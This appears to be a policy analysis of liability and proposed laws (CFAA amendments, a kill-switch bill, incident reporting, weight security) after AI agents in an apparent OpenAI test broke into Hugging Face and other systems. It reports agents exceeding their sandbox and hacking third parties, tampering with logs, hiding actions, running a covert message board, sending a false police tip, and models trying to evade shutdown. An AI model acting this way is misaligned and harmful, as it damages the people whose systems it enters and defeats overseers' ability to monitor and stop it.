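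The argument for human responsibility is weaker here because the lab couldn't have prevented the break-in at a reasonable cost, so it would be unfair to convict anyone. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares cases in which a dangerous thing killed someone and finds that blame depends heavily on earlier warnings. Marjorie Knoller's dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times before they killed a neighbour in San Francisco, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire, arguing that it knew about the design flaw, but the jury acquitted. A lab that followed up every warning would be much less blameworthy than Knoller.

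(These were homicide cases, where recklessness can be enough for a conviction. A reckless lab might therefore face prosecution if its agent killed a patient, but not if the agent only copied the patient's records.)

Finding a lab blameless doesn't settle who should pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab makes 50,000 test runs a year and one in 10,000 ends in an escape despite every reasonable precaution. The lab should expect about five escapes a year. It can't know which runs will end that way, but it knows that it is imposing this risk on other people, and it benefits from the tests. It could also budget for the cost, which a hospital can't do for an attack it has no reason to expect.

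This is a good argument for making the lab pay without proof of fault. Under Ohm's proposal, the lab would have to pay for damage to critical infrastructure, but a victim that lost only data might still have to prove negligence. If "answering" for a break-in means paying for it, the human-responsibility view still holds in this case. But the special-case view is right that existing law might not make the lab pay.

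The two sides could still disagree about whether the new rule should mention AI. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, thinks hacking laws should be neutral about technology. A rule for anyone who releases a dangerous program would also cover Khlaaf's imaginary researcher, and courts wouldn't have to decide what counts as an AI agent. A rule limited to AI could include duties that make little sense for other software, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

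### A state that runs a stolen model

A foreign intelligence service could steal a lab's best model, remove the model's refusals and run it on the service's own machines. The model might then break into hospitals in several countries, including some that an officer chose and others that no one told it to attack.

The state stole the model, ran it and gave it its goals, so the state is responsible for both kinds of break-in. Ohm's test would hardly be needed, because there would be real officers to name. But holding the state responsible would help the hospitals very little. Liability works on a company because courts can reach its bank accounts, offices and managers, and because customers and investors read the judgment. A foreign intelligence service has none of these within reach, and its government can deny everything.

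Victims of AI hacking often wouldn't know whom to accuse. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a summary of an article that tests five legal doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, on different kinds of AI agent and finds that all five fail when nobody can identify who built or deployed the agent. Special rules for AI agents would have the same weakness, because they would also require a defendant.

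A court could reach only the lab that lost the model. A hospital might argue that the lab's poor security made the attack possible. It would have to show that the intruder was that model, which would be very hard without a copy to examine. It would also have to show that reasonable security would have stopped the theft. That argument might work if the lab had left itself open to criminals. It would be much weaker if a leading cyber power had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the theft, since no lab yet knows how to reliably stop such an operation.

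Liability could give labs a reason to protect their weights better, but it can't do much about a state that has already stolen them. It is more useful to act before a theft, by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and strictly limiting what can leave the network.

Khlaaf is less worried about states with AI agents. She points out that states have always been able to hire enough human hackers to attack companies on a large scale, and that capable open models haven't led to a visible rise in people spending millions on such attacks. She is right that a state doesn't need a stolen model to hack a hospital. Preventing model theft denies a state only the abilities it can't yet download or build itself.

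## What new rules have been proposed?

Courts can reach an AI company much more easily than a foreign spy agency, so nearly all the new proposals target companies. Some would make companies liable when their AI agents break into other people's computers. Others would let the government shut down a model, or require companies to report incidents and protect their models' weights. None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

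### Making companies liable

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA, which currently punishes only people who meant to break in. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would expose both the developers who build an agent and the operators who run it to criminal charges and lawsuits. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a summary in Chinese, gives a different test for each:

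- A developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and didn't take reasonable measures to prevent it.
- An operator is liable if it knew that its agent would “recklessly” cause damage or loss by hacking.

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could both bring cases. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and operator. It knew its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable. The sandbox would count in OpenAI's favour, and the missing filters and the decision to continue after the June alert would count against it. Hawley has already called the test “reckless” in a letter with 16 questions about the attack, according to IAPP. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case than under current law.

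The operator test is less clear. If a prosecutor had to prove that OpenAI knew its agents would do damage, the case would probably fail, as it would now. But Roll Call describes the operator's offence as reckless deployment, which would be much easier to prove. Whatever the exact wording, nobody could go to prison under the act for the July break-in, because the US Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

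The developer test would be a big change, because "should have known" is a negligence standard, and serious crimes usually require more than negligence. Nearly every frontier lab would meet the first half of the test, since the most capable models can all hack to some degree. A developer's guilt would then depend on what counts as a reasonable measure, which companies need to know before they start testing a model. This is especially hard to define for companies that publish their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals. If a reasonable measure had to withstand that retraining, publishing a capable model would be legally very risky.

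Most of the opposition is to regulation in general. Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed at Hawley's hearing that the US has to stay ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules, Stanciuc reports. Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be “liable for what they build and generate”. That supports keeping the current law only if it already makes creators liable. Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, “and yet no one could be liable under current law”. He is probably right about the hacking laws, though a victim might still win a negligence claim. If Bessent wants companies to be reliably liable, he has a reason to support a bill like Hawley's.

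Graham reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it as still being planned.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers and would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Ohm's proposal to the Senate was narrower. He suggested strict liability for the most serious harm and a new right under the CFAA to sue when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The new right would improve on victims' existing right to sue only if it dropped the need to prove intent.

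Trahan released a draft of her bill on 7 October, the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### A power to shut models down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a model. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company only if it passes two size tests:

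- The AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices.
- The company offers the system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Read literally, the second test leaves a gap of up to a year. A model that went on sale in March 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so its developer might not be covered for that model until 2027, and the model could be at its most capable relative to others before then. The first test might not cover a distilled model, which may cost far less to develop than the model it imitates. The department could close both gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

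A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users and suspend accounts that pose a risk. It would also have to report a “covered incident” within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something nobody intended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
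- It hides an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it or shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

After an incident, the department could order the company to act once it had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate, so it might mean suspending a few accounts instead of the whole model. The company would have to preserve the weights and records for investigators. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the order would stand. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

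Fines run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency rules. After 25 days at the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a full year's revenue from the model.

The main objection is that the bill addresses the wrong failure. Klonick made this point about kill switches in general, since OpenAI could already have stopped its test, and two limits in the bill's text support her further. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It also covers only companies that offer the system to others, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes these limits alongside the facts of the breach.

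The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not under OpenAI's control. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably reply that the exclusion still applied. The case for covering GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, is somewhat stronger because that model was on sale.

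Lieu's office published a text dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The mismatch probably arose because the sponsors wrote the bill for a different danger, a commercial model that causes a disaster or resists being switched off, and then cited the breach when they introduced it. The bill may still be useful against that danger. Deleting the exclusion for testing might flood the department with reports of harmless misbehaviour in sandboxes, so a better amendment would cover any test in which a model reaches someone else's computers without permission.

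Semafor raises the opposite worry, that a shutdown might not work. A model facing shutdown might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch, and Semafor notes that models have already tried all three. Testing a shutdown system in advance is therefore more important. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down, but the detailed standards for doing so would be voluntary.

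Other countries worry instead that the US could cut off their access to American AI models, which many of them use. The US government had already abruptly restricted some of these models in 2026. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill uses the same term in its name, so passing it would not help the diplomats make their case.

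In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the end of the year. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be in a better position to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest leadership post and will control the House from January.

### Standards and outside testing

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which focuses on organisations that use AI agents. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for using agents securely, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Axios article that Lawler republished. The standards would cover how to test agents, check what they do and keep logs that nobody can alter. Organisations would also keep an up-to-date inventory of all their agents.

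Secure logs would have helped OpenAI, whose models sometimes tried to tamper with their own message logs. An inventory would have helped less, because OpenAI knew it was running the agents but not what they were doing. An inventory at Hugging Face wouldn't have listed the intruders. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The bill's supporters include the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which might sell products that help customers comply.

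NIST's standards could matter more if Congress also passed Hawley and Murphy's bill. A court could compare a developer's measures with the standards when deciding whether those measures were reasonable, and the developer could make the same comparison before starting a test.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the FTC set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, though this wouldn't do much about a model that is not for sale. Warner cited the Hugging Face breach when he introduced the bill on 21 July, but he had published a draft in June, before the breach, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

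Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, made a proposal at the September hearing that addresses the actual problem more directly. He wants Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outside researchers have the same access as employees while a company develops a model and uses it internally. Such researchers might have objected in June when OpenAI let its test continue. Their value would depend on whether they could warn someone outside the company. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal have a separate bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control.

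### Reporting incidents

Companies didn't have to disclose most of the 2026 incidents under the state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, shows why. It generally gives developers 15 days to report a “critical safety incident” to the state's emergency services office, but it defines such incidents narrowly:

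- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

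The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it cost close to $1 billion. The last category comes closest to covering it, because the agents tried to hide their actions and the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception. OpenAI could still argue that the incident didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The smaller cases fit the categories even less well. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions that OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May.

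The definition is just as narrow for theft. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a lab's best weights, this law would require the lab to report it only if someone was hurt as a result, and by then it might be too late for anyone to prepare. According to 葉, Ohm told the Senate that companies have no general duty to report when their frontier models are hacked or exploited by an adversary.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

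A reporting deadline also helps only once a company knows what its agents have done. OpenAI was late to discover its role in the Hugging Face attack, though it then disclosed that role faster than any of these laws would have required. Reporting rules therefore need to come with a duty for companies to monitor their agents.

Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would report to the Department of Homeland Security, and non-public information in the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption would protect details a hacker could use, but victims might never find out they were hacked. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's health insurance system, and the government didn't learn of it until September. A duty to tell the victim promptly would have addressed this case. Australia's prime minister called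 the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government is now working on stricter AI rules.

In October, a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the police a false tip. The group warned that it would not tolerate “delayed notification”, Stanciuc reports. The warning may well work on companies that want good relations with the White House. But without a law that defines an incident and sets a deadline and a penalty, companies can't tell what they have to report, and a later administration could drop the demand.

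Congress might also stop states from filling the gap. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan, would set up federal oversight of frontier AI. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing “new substantive obligations” on developers for incident reporting, audits and transparency about risks. California then probably couldn't widen its definition to include break-ins. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead keep stricter state laws, but a week later there was still no matching bill text. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

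### Protecting the weights

The rules on weight security mostly require companies to have a plan. Under California's law, a large developer must publish a framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. It must follow the framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify which attackers the defences have to stop, so a lab could comply by openly aiming for SL2 and reaching it.

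A draft federal bill from June 2026 takes a similar approach. According to ArcaMax, it would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they secure non-public weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Fines would be much larger, at up to $1 million a day. Covering internal use improves on rules that start when a product goes on sale, but the draft's threshold for catastrophe is as high as California's, so a company could comply without planning for an ordinary break-in.

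The European Union asks for somewhat more. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a company sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders (roughly RAND's SL3), as well as any other attackers the company expects. The code doesn't explicitly require protection against the most capable states. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office, even if no one is hurt. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it is less clear what it requires for models that a company only uses internally.

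On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on “super intelligence” and an agreement with AI companies called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump described the commitment as “morally binding”, which means nobody can enforce it in court. According to Roll Call, the commitment makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely, with “layers of controls and audits”. Senator Andy Kim, the top Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, thinks there is growing agreement in Congress that voluntary commitments aren't enough. Hawley accused the companies of asking for regulation while trying to write it themselves and seeking an exemption from antitrust law.

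None of these rules would force a lab at SL3 to reach SL4. A legislature could require that by specifying the class of attacker a lab must be able to stop, setting a deadline and having government testers check compliance. The deadline would have to be realistic, since Gekker and colleagues think reaching SL4 would take two or three years. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to a lab that misses it, because labs would treat a small fine as a business expense.

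International steps have been weaker still. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing “where appropriate”, but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

### People, companies or the model

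All of the bills, even those with “rogue” or “kill” in their names, place every duty on people and organisations, and none would put an AI system on trial. They differ in what they try to change.

| Proposal | What it mainly acts on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators, through criminal charges and lawsuits | Not passed |
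| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers, through lawsuits | Published as a draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The model, which the government could have shut down | In committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Organisations that use agents, mostly through voluntary standards | Not passed |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Companies that sell agents, through vetting | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Developers, through federal oversight | Sponsors revising it |

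According to IAPP, Senator Bernie Sanders has been planning a bill to ban labs from developing superintelligence and to pause AI development more broadly.

Shutting down a model can be quicker than suing the company that made it, which matters if an AI agent is inside a hospital's network at that moment. But a shutdown order works only on computers the company controls. If a state had already stolen the model's weights, the order would shut down the company's copy, including for any defenders using it, and leave the state's copy running.
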